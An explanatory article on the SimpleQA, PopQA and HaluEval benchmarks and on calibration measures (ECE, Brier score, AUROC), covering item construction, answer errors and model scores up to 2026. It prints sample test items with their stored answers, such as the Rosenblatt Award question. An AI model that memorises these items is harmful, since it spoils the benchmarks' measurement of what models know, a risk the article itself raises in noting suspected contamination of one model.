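# SimpleQA, PopQA and HaluEval: testing whether a language model's confidence matches what it knows

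## What the three tests ask and what calibration means

SimpleQA, PopQA and HaluEval are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with stored answers that researchers use to score large language models. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. These models write fluently whether or not they have learned the fact a question calls for, which makes their errors hard to spot. SimpleQA and PopQA measure how often a model answers factual questions correctly. HaluEval measures how well a model recognises false or unsupported statements in a text. Researchers also use all three to study calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

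Much of this work uses closed-book question answering, in which the model receives only the question, without a search engine or documents. It has to answer from its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The facts it can produce this way are its parametric knowledge. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), which introduced PopQA, compared closed-book answers with answers given after a search program had placed one Wikipedia paragraph before the question. For a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, adding the paragraph changed the answer from wrong to right on 17% of the questions and from right to wrong on 10%. A score obtained with search therefore depends on the search program as well as the model, so it is a poor measure of what the model itself knows.

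A model that lacks a fact may still answer in the same assured tone it uses for a true answer. False or unsupported content presented as fact is called a hallucination. The model may instead decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. A user who reads "I don't know" will look elsewhere, but may not after reading a wrong name. A benchmark that counts only right answers gives no credit for either response, so its score doesn't distinguish between them.

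### One item from each test

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions that each have a single answer. For example, the stored answer to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is Michio Sugeno. A version of ChatGPT with written instructions grades each reply by comparing it with the stored answer. "Michio Sugeno" is correct, and another name is incorrect. "I don't know" counts as "not attempted", as does a suggestion to look the answer up online. For Wei and colleagues, the ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible and does not attempt those where it is not confident. A model can do that only if it has some way to tell the two kinds of question apart.

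A typical PopQA item is "What is George Rankin's occupation?", with the answer "politician". Mallen and colleagues recorded the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject as a rough measure of how much people write about that subject on the web. *ballast evalsets*, a Hugging Face dataset that includes PopQA items, lists 142 views for Rankin and 287,843 for Edgar Allan Poe, about whom PopQA has the same question. The Rankin item also lists accepted synonyms such as "political leader". *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024), which used PopQA to test several ways of measuring confidence, counts these synonyms as an advantage because they lower the risk of marking a right answer wrong. A reply is graded correct if an accepted answer appears anywhere in it. There is no separate grade for abstention, so "I don't know" counts as wrong.

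In HaluEval, the model judges an answer instead of producing one. One item in *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) asks for the political party of the man who officially opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative", and ChatGPT wrote a plausible false one, "Labour Party". The model under test reads the question with one of these two answers and must reply "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer contains false or hallucinated information. It gets no supporting passage, so it has to draw on its parametric knowledge here too. In another part of HaluEval, the model reads a news article with a summary of it, a task closer to careful reading than to recall.

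HaluEval also contains 5,000 ChatGPT replies to ordinary user requests, labelled by human annotators. In one, a user asks for the oldest photo of a cat, and ChatGPT names an 1840 daguerreotype called "Cat with Blue Ribbon". Annotators labelled the reply a "hallucination" because existing sources do not verify the claim. So a reply can count as hallucinated in HaluEval even though nobody has shown it to be false.

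| Test | Size | Source of the items | Form of answer | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4,326 questions | People hired to write questions and support the answers with web pages | Short free text; the model may decline | A language model assigns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted" |
| PopQA | About 14,000 questions | Facts from the database Wikidata, put into 16 question templates | Short free text | Correct if the reply contains an accepted answer, word for word |
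| HaluEval | 35,000 samples | 30,000 false texts written by ChatGPT from items in older datasets, plus 5,000 ChatGPT replies with human labels | "Yes" or "No" | Comparison with the stored label |

### Hallucination and factuality

Researchers disagree about what should count as a hallucination. Li and colleagues apply the word to content that conflicts with a source or cannot be verified against factual knowledge. In *HalluLens*, a later benchmark, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for a narrower definition based on what the model had access to. They call an output a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data (extrinsic) or with the text the user supplied (intrinsic). They treat factuality, meaning whether the output is true of the world, as a separate matter.

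Bang and colleagues use two Olympic examples to distinguish hallucinations from failures of factuality. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and a user asks, after the 2024 Paris Games, when the latest Summer Olympics took place. If the model answers "Tokyo, 2021", the answer is false but agrees with the training data, so they count it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. In the second example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The answer "Paris" is true of the real Games, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

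By this standard SimpleQA and PopQA measure factuality. Their stored answers come from web pages and Wikidata, and researchers can seldom check what was in a model's training data. If a model names the wrong winner of the Rosenblatt Award, it may have made up the name or repeated an error from a web page. Bang and colleagues would call only the first a hallucination, but both answers get the same grade. The broader sense of "hallucination", which Wei and colleagues also use, fits what these tests can grade.

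The narrower definition is also useful because, as Bang and colleagues point out, abstention prevents hallucinated content but does not add factual knowledge. A model that declined every question in SimpleQA would never hallucinate there, but it would know no more than before. A drop in wrong answers alone is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything.

### What calibration means

Confidence, in this literature, is a number between 0 and 1 attached to an answer. Researchers get it in several ways, for instance by asking the model to write down a percentage or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back. Whatever its source, the number is calibrated if it can be read as a probability of being right:

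$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Wei and colleagues give the example that when a perfectly calibrated model states 75% confidence, it is right 75% of the time. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers, not a single answer. One wrong answer at 75% confidence doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get a quarter of such answers wrong.

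"Correct" has a different meaning in HaluEval. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 question-and-answer pairs from it, half of them with hallucinated answers, and had each model state its confidence that the given answer was right. The formula still applies, but it now describes a model's confidence in an answer it didn't write.

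The usual measures are easiest to understand with an invented example. A model answers 100 questions and gives each answer one of three confidence levels.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 points |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0 points |

The model gets 49 of the 100 answers right, so its accuracy is 49%. Its mean confidence is (50 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.2) / 100, or 67%, so it is overconfident by 18 percentage points. Most of this overconfidence comes from the answers given at 90% confidence, two in five of which are wrong. The model is calibrated on the answers given at 20%.

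### Expected calibration error

The most common summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

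Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$. A perfect score is 0, and the example gives 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.18.

The absolute value bars in the formula remove the sign, so ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In the example, ECE equals the overconfidence because no group is underconfident. Suppose instead that 12 of the 20 answers at 20% had been right. Accuracy would rise to 57% and overconfidence would fall to 10 points, but ECE would rise to 0.26, because the model would be underconfident in its 20% answers and overconfident in its high-confidence ones. Michael and colleagues therefore report ECE and overconfidence separately.

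ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so values from different papers are comparable only if their bins are comparable. If answers at 51% and 59% confidence share a bin, overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in the other. Michael and colleagues use ten equal intervals and an eleventh bin for answers given with complete certainty. Wei and colleagues use 15 intervals for the confidence that models state on SimpleQA.

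### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence in each answer, $p_i$, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, so the 50 answers at 90% add 30 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 = 16.5. The answers at 60% add 7.8 and those at 20% add 3.2. The total is 27.5, and dividing it by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.275.

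*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes this score as strictly proper, which means that a model does best, on average, by giving its true chance of being right and does worse with any other number. A line of algebra shows why. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model gives confidence $p$, the expected cost is

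$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and only the term $(p-q)^2$ depends on what the model reports. It vanishes when $p = q$.

The same algebra splits the score of the whole example into two parts. The first, 0.048, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, and it measures poor calibration. The remaining 0.227 arises because the groups contain both right and wrong answers. This part shrinks when a model's confidence sorts the answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The Brier score depends on both calibration and sorting, so a single value does not show which of them is causing a poor score.

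### AUROC

AUROC measures the sorting alone. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a dataset of answers and stated confidences from 33 models, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. Ties count as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

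The example has 49 right answers and 51 wrong ones, which make 2,499 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,170 of them. Each of the 30 right answers at 90% ranks above the 31 wrong ones at 60% or 20%, and each of the 15 right answers at 60% ranks above the 16 wrong ones at 20%. The 889 ties count as half, so AUROC is (1,170 + 444.5) / 2,499, or about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

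The curve in the name comes from varying the confidence threshold for accepting an answer. At a threshold of 90%, a user accepts 61% of the right answers and 39% of the wrong ones. At 60%, the shares are 92% and 69%. Plotting the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every threshold gives the curve, and the area under it is again 0.65.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the model had given 9%, 6% and 2% instead of 90%, 60% and 20%, AUROC would be the same, even though the numbers would be badly wrong as probabilities.

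### Three separate quantities

A model that gets the same 49 questions right but gives every answer 49% confidence has an ECE of 0. Its Brier score is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25, which is better than the 0.275 of the model in the example. But every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to believe.

A third model gives the same answers as the model in the example, but its confidence in each group has been corrected to match the share of answers that were right, so 90% becomes 60%, 60% becomes 50%, and 20% stays the same.

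| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 49% | 67% | 0.18 | 0.275 | 0.65 |
| The example with corrected confidence | 49% | 49% | 0 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| 49% on every answer | 49% | 49% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

All three models know the same amount, if knowledge is measured by accuracy. ECE cannot distinguish the corrected model from the one that always gives 49% confidence, but a user would notice the difference. With the corrected model, the user can keep only the answers in the top confidence group and be right 60% of the time. The constant model gives every answer the same confidence, so the user must keep all of them or none. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* notes that selective prediction (answering only above a confidence threshold) depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong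 ones. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) makes the same criticism of ECE, using the example of a model that gives 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is near zero, but its confidence does not show which answers are more likely to be right.

Correcting the example model's confidence changed its calibration but not its discrimination. Something similar is possible with real models, although rescaling confidence cannot supply facts that a model lacks. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, in which the researchers used 1,000 questions to find the rescaling of the model's confidence that gave the lowest ECE. They treat AUROC as unaffected because rescaling preserves the order of the confidences. That is true of any correction that keeps the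 order, but only approximately true of their method, temperature scaling, which can reorder a few answers when a question has four options.

Accuracy does not determine the other two quantities in practice either. Michael and colleagues had models guess a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached, and state how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years of the true age. Claude Haiku 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 53.0% and 53.8%, but their ECEs were 0.267 and 0.025. The ECEs differed because Haiku's confidence averaged 79.8%, while Gemini's averaged 53.4%.

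A less accurate model can have better discrimination. Cacioli tested four small open models on trivia questions, using the probabilities each model assigned to its own words as its confidence. The least accurate, a base version of Llama 3 that answered 47.8% of questions correctly, had the highest AUROC, 0.847. Gemma 2 was the most accurate at 62.7% and had the lowest AUROC, 0.760. Four models are too few to establish a trade-off, and on a second set of questions Cacioli found no rank correlation between accuracy and a related measure of how informative the confidence was. But the result does show that high accuracy does not guarantee that a model's confidence will pick out its mistakes.

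## SimpleQA: hard questions with one checkable answer

If a benchmark's stored answer is false, a model that gives the true one at 95% confidence counts as wrong and looks overconfident. OpenAI therefore limited SimpleQA to questions whose answers are short and easy to check. Wei and colleagues accept that this limits what the test can show, because nobody yet knows whether a model that does well on short factual questions also gets its facts right in a long reply.

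### Writing the questions

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to write the questions. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer, so the trainers often worded questions more narrowly than people do in conversation. Wei and colleagues give the example of asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met. "Chicago" and the name of the law firm where they both worked are each correct, so a trainer had to ask "which city" or "which company". For the same reason, trainers wrote "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

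The answer also had to stay the same over time. A character in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* may have a new partner in a later season, so a question about her partner had to name the season. OpenAI did not let trainers add "as of 2023" instead, because it thought this would make the questions contrived. Every question had to be answerable by 31 December 2023, so training data about later events does not help a model.

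OpenAI made the set difficult by testing each question on its own models. The trainer read four replies and marked each one as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the trainer had to write a different question. For most of the project, all four replies came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, one came from the weaker GPT-3.5 instead, which let in slightly easier questions and made the test more informative about small models. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), describes the rule more loosely, saying that most questions had to draw a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.

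Under this rule, a question could enter the set with only one incorrect reply out of four. The rule excluded questions that all four models declined to answer, because declining is not an incorrect answer. It therefore selects questions that lead a model to say something false, which are not quite the same as questions whose answers models don't know. This selection can also change the calibration that researchers measure on the set.

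Wei and colleagues chose questions because GPT-4 failed them, so they also tested four of Anthropic's Claude models to check whether the questions were hard for another company's models. The best of the four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. The questions therefore seem hard for more than just OpenAI's models, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of them and might have got some of those right by guessing.

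### Checking the answers

OpenAI first used ChatGPT, prompted with a few examples, to find questions that broke a rule, for instance by leaving out the unit of measurement, and the trainers revised those questions. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and judged whether the question had a single answer that would not change. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed or the second trainer objected to it.

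The two trainers together supplied two to four sources for each question, and OpenAI required these to come from at least two different website domains. This gives some protection against a mistake on a single site, but less against a mistake that one site has copied from another. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and many other sites reuse its text. The next most common source is Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis, with 410 questions.

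After finalizing the question set, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 questions drawn at random. The trainer's answers matched the stored ones on 94.4% of them. Wei and colleagues read the 56 mismatches and found that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected a correct answer in 15 cases. In seven, the trainer's answer was incomplete, for example giving only a year when the question asked for a month and year. In six, the trainer had contradicted the source they cited. The other 28 mismatches were due to faults in the questions.

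Careful wording cannot fully prevent the most common faults. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagreed. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. A few questions had more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

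Wei and colleagues found 28 faults in a sample of 1,000 questions, so they estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA, or roughly 130 questions, is faulty. The margin of error is about one percentage point either way. The true share is more likely to be above the estimate than below it, because the check can miss faults. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate assumes the grader never accepted a wrong answer. The check also cannot find a false answer that all three trainers took from the same web page, because their answers would agree.

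A 3% error rate in the stored answers hardly affects the ranking of models that get 40% of the questions right, but it matters more for the answers a strong model is most sure of. Suppose a model gives 98% confidence to a group of answers, and 98% of them are true. If 3% of the true answers are marked wrong because the stored answer is faulty, the graded accuracy is about 95%, and the model looks overconfident by three points even though it is perfectly calibrated.

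### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in stages and reported the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the questions left after each stage. The F-score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly every question, so its F-score on the final set (55.6%) is almost the same as its accuracy (55.3%).

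| Stage | Questions removed | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Questions that share a source page | 1,231 | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Near-duplicates in meaning | 224 | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Near-duplicates in wording | 207 | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Publisher restrictions | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance of answer types and topics | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0% |
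| Conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 101 | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Conflicting sources, numeric answers | 44 | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accepted ranges added to numeric answers | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Easier questions | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The first stage removed more than a quarter of the original questions because they shared a source page with another question. Haas and colleagues suspect that the trainers' incentives caused this overlap. A trainer can save time by taking several questions from one article, but the test then depends heavily on what that trainer happened to read. The researchers kept one question per page, choosing where possible one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly.

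They then looked for near-duplicates in two ways. First, an embedding model turned each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for questions with similar meanings, and the researchers thinned out questions whose similarity exceeded 0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical. Second, they used TF-IDF, which compares the words themselves and gives more weight to rare ones, and reviewed every case above 0.4 by hand. SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when different Colombian municipalities were founded, eight about the codes of Indian transport offices and seven about episodes of *South Park*. The Colombian questions make up 2.7% of the set, so a model trained on a good list of founding dates could gain almost three points, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier o3 on the finished version.

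Haas and colleagues next removed 809 questions whose source pages belonged to publishers that had opted out of AI training by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Publishers can opt out using a file called robots.txt. For many SimpleQA questions, only a few websites contain the answer, and if those sites have opted out, a wrong reply may just mean that the developer respected their wishes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score hardly changed after the removal. The scores before and after imply that it had answered about 53% of the removed questions correctly, so it must have learned many of these facts anyway, perhaps from other pages or before the publishers opted out.

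The researchers then thinned out the most common kinds of answer. A third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, so a model that is unusually bad at dates gets a low score however much else it knows. The research institute Epoch AI, which runs the Google version itself, lists the make-up of the final set in Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*:

| Type of answer | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
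| Date | 32.8% | 22% |
| Person | 24.1% | 20% |
| Number | 15.3% | 19% |
| Place | 9.9% | 15% |
| Other | 18.0% | 25% |

Haas and colleagues looked for faulty answers by comparing the original source pages with what several models with search access found. They corrected some stored answers and removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one answer. For questions about quantities, they allowed the sources to differ from the stored figure by up to 5% and removed another 44 questions whose sources differed by more.

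These 145 questions are 12% of the 1,218 that had reached this point, four times OpenAI's estimate of 3%. But 12% is probably too high for SimpleQA as a whole, because by then the researchers had repeatedly favoured questions that three strong models got wrong. A question with a false stored answer is likely to be one of those, since a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The result still suggests that when every strong model fails a question, the question is more likely than usual to be flawed.

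Cleaning the test raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 58.4%. Of those 4.4 points, 1.9 came from a grading change that removed no questions. The researchers added a range of acceptable values to numeric answers where appropriate. The model was the same before and after, so some of the errors originally counted against it were errors in the test.

The easier set left developers less room to show improvement, so Haas and colleagues also removed 73 questions that leading models had all answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score then fell from 58.4% to 55.6%. If it had also answered those 73 correctly, removing them would lower its score to about 55.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the fall. The final score is close to the original 55.1% only because cleaning the set raised the score by about as much as removing the easy questions lowered it.

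The same is true of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested, whose average score was almost identical on the two versions. However, GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model were two of the three models whose errors had guided the selection, so the selection probably explains at least part of these losses.

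In a final manual review, the researchers repaired broken or irrelevant links and corrected dates that were more or less precise than the question required. They also labelled 7.3% of the questions as needing several steps and 3.7% as needing reasoning. A question about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, needs several steps, and a model may know both birth dates but subtract them wrongly. For most questions, though, a wrong answer is a failure of recall.

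Scores on the smaller set are less precise. For a model that gets 55% right, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points on 1,000 questions and 1.5 on 4,326. A lead of one or two points on SimpleQA Verified is therefore weak evidence that one model knows more than another.

### Why the test excludes search

The features that make SimpleQA easy to grade also make it easy for a model with a search engine. Each question came from a web page and has one answer, supported by at least two sites, so a model that can search only has to find one of those pages and copy the answer. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools score nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, and they recommend using it only to measure parametric knowledge. Without tools, the 13 models they tested ranged from 10% to 55% correct, differences that would be hidden if they all scored close to 100%.

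Search systems still make mistakes on these questions. For the *New York Times*, the start-up Oumi ran all 4,326 of them through Google Search and checked the AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's models write above the search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% were correct in October 2025, when the summaries used Gemini 2, and 91% were correct in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. In one of the errors, Google found the website that lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame but still claimed there was no record of his induction. Because this error came from misreading a source, it doesn't show which facts the model has stored.

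Google objected, correctly, that SimpleQA contains incorrect information. OpenAI estimates that 3% of the questions are faulty. If that is right, they explain at most a third of the 9% of answers that Oumi marked wrong. Oumi's checker was also a language model and will have made some mistakes.

Oumi also checked whether the pages Google linked to supported its answers. The share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. Some of these answers may have come from the model's weights rather than the linked pages. If so, the 91% combines recall and search, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

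Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) tests recall and search with different questions. The closed-book part has 2,104 questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. In the search part, every model uses the same search tool, and the questions often require several facts in sequence. For one question, the model must identify three Olympic boxers from their matches and nationalities, then add up their birth years.

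Half of the closed-book questions in that suite are private, so developers cannot train on them, even by accident. OpenAI published all of SimpleQA's questions and answers, so SimpleQA lacks this protection. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated, meaning that it was trained on the benchmark's questions. A model that has memorised the answers gets a high score even without a search tool, but that score is poor evidence of how many other facts of the same kind it knows.

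### Closed-book scores since 2024

In OpenAI's original tests in 2024, the best model, o1-preview, answered 42.7% of SimpleQA correctly, and GPT-4o mini answered 8.6%. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified by the end of 2025. DeepSeek published a comparison with its V4 Pro model in spring 2026, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 75.6%.

| Model | Reported in | Version of the test | Answered correctly | Source |
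|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | SimpleQA | 38.2% | Wei and colleagues |
| o1-preview | 2024 | SimpleQA | 42.7% | Wei and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | SimpleQA Verified | 34.4% | Haas and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | SimpleQA Verified | 50.9% | Haas and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | SimpleQA Verified | 55.3% | Haas and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | SimpleQA Verified | 72.1% | Google DeepMind |
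| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | SimpleQA Verified | 45.3% | DeepSeek |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | SimpleQA Verified | 46.2% | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | SimpleQA Verified | 57.9% | DeepSeek |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | SimpleQA Verified | 75.6% | DeepSeek |

GPT-4o's scores on the two versions of the test differ by four points, so the versions are not interchangeable, but that difference is small compared with the rise in the best score from 43% to 76%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro fails about a quarter of the questions, so the closed-book test still has room to separate strong models.

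Google's models account for nearly all of the rise in the top scores. GPT-5.4 scored lower in 2026 than GPT-5 had in 2025, and GPT-5.1 scored lower than both, at 34.9%, in Google's launch table for Gemini 3 Pro, which Kellogg (2025) transcribed. These lower scores don't show that OpenAI's newer models know fewer facts, because the tables come from different companies, which may have used different settings, and under plain accuracy declining to answer counts the same as a wrong answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 29.3% in Google's table, but it declined to answer 64% of the questions when Epoch AI asked them without further instructions. Since August 2026 Epoch AI has told models to guess and has withdrawn its older scores, so its new results are not comparable with those in developers' tables.

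Recent reports that include the test generally use SimpleQA Verified, as DeepSeek's 2026 comparison and Epoch AI's own runs do. Some of the latest reports leave out both versions. Google DeepMind's model cards *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) have no SimpleQA row in their results tables, although the company's overview of its benchmarks, *Evals*, still listed SimpleQA Verified in September. The August card therefore also lacks SimpleQA scores for the newer models it covers from other companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The contents list of Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how that company ranks models, includes its own knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, but neither version of SimpleQA.

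## PopQA: questions sorted by how well known their subject is

PopQA covers both famous and obscure subjects and records how well known each one is, so researchers can test whether a model's accuracy falls as the subjects become more obscure, and whether its confidence falls too. A low score on SimpleQA doesn't show which kind of facts a model lacks, because OpenAI chose the questions its own models had got wrong.

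### From a database entry to a question

Wikidata stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Thomas Jefferson Kaye, occupation, singer-songwriter). Mallen and colleagues wrote a question template by hand for each of 16 relations, including director, author, place of birth and capital. The occupation template turns the Kaye triple into "What is Thomas Jefferson Kaye's occupation?"

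The accepted answers are all the objects that Wikidata lists for the same subject and relation, and their alternative names. Wikidata also lists Kaye as a record producer, so "record producer" and "music producer" count as correct, as do several spellings of "singer-songwriter". The last step records the monthly views of Kaye's Wikipedia page, 336, as his popularity. Across PopQA, popularity ranges from 2 to about 15 million monthly views.

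Most subjects in Wikidata are obscure, so a plain random draw would have contained too few famous ones to compare. Mallen and colleagues therefore favoured subjects that web pages mention often. They measured how frequently each subject's names appear in a sample of web text, called this frequency $f$, and drew a random number $R$ between 0 and 1. They kept the triple only if $f > e^{8R-6}$. Solving for $R$ gives the chance of keeping it:

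$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{\ln f + 6}{8}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Between those limits, a subject that web pages mention ten times as often is 29 percentage points more likely to enter the set. The researchers also stopped collecting triples for a relation once they had 2,000. An overall PopQA score depends on this mix, so it is not the share of Wikidata's facts that a model knows. The comparison between famous and obscure subjects depends on it much less.

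### Popularity and accuracy in 2022

Mallen and colleagues tested ten models, from GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters to two versions of GPT-3. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, and a GPT-Neo model with 20 billion parameters answered 25%. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-3 only the question, but gave the other models 15 examples with answers first. The comparison may therefore understate GPT-3's lead.

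Nearly all of that lead came from questions about better-known subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 scored 19%, the 20-billion-parameter model 16% and a 6-billion-parameter model 15%. Those questions are 28% of the set, so the overall scores imply that GPT-3 got about 41% of the remaining questions right and the 20-billion-parameter model about 28.5%, a gap of more than 12 points.

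Mallen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and whether the model answered correctly. It was about 0.4 for the later of the two GPT-3 versions and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo. A small model gets most questions wrong even when the subject is famous, so its accuracy varies little with popularity. They concluded that larger models recall facts about somewhat less popular subjects, but that models of any practical size would still miss most facts about obscure subjects.

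### Whether the gap remains

Small open models still find PopQA hard. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, tested six of them closed-book, before and after a short course of extra training:

| Model | PopQA before training | PopQA after training | SimpleQA before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.5% | 26.3% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 17.7% | 22.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0% | 36.7% | 5.7% |
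| Qwen3 8B | 21.5% | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 26.5% | 38.7% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 18.9% | 32.0% | 2.0% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 comes within three points of GPT-3's 2022 score on PopQA. The same models get almost nothing right on SimpleQA, so PopQA is the more informative test for models of this size.

The training rewarded correct final answers and sentences whose subject and object often appear near each other in Wikipedia. Its questions came from two other datasets, so it probably taught the models few of PopQA's facts, yet Qwen3 14B gained 13 points. The model's original score must have understated what it could produce, perhaps partly because refusals counted as wrong answers. Averaged over the six models, accuracy rose by 7.0 points on the least popular quarter of the questions and 12.3 on the most popular quarter, which widened the gap between them.

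None of these six is a leading commercial model, and the evidence on leading commercial models comes from other question sets. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models lack obscure facts or store them but fail to recall them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the text leading up to the fact. If the model could complete the statement, or answer a question about it with that text in view, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked four questions about each fact without the text, two of them in reverse (for example, asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played). A model had to get all four right to count as knowing the fact.

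GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this standard, but the leading models couldn't recall 25–33% without reasoning first. The share of facts stored differed by only a few percentage points between popular and obscure facts, but the share recalled often differed by more than 25 points. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The leading text, about 100 words on average, may have helped a model work out some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess.

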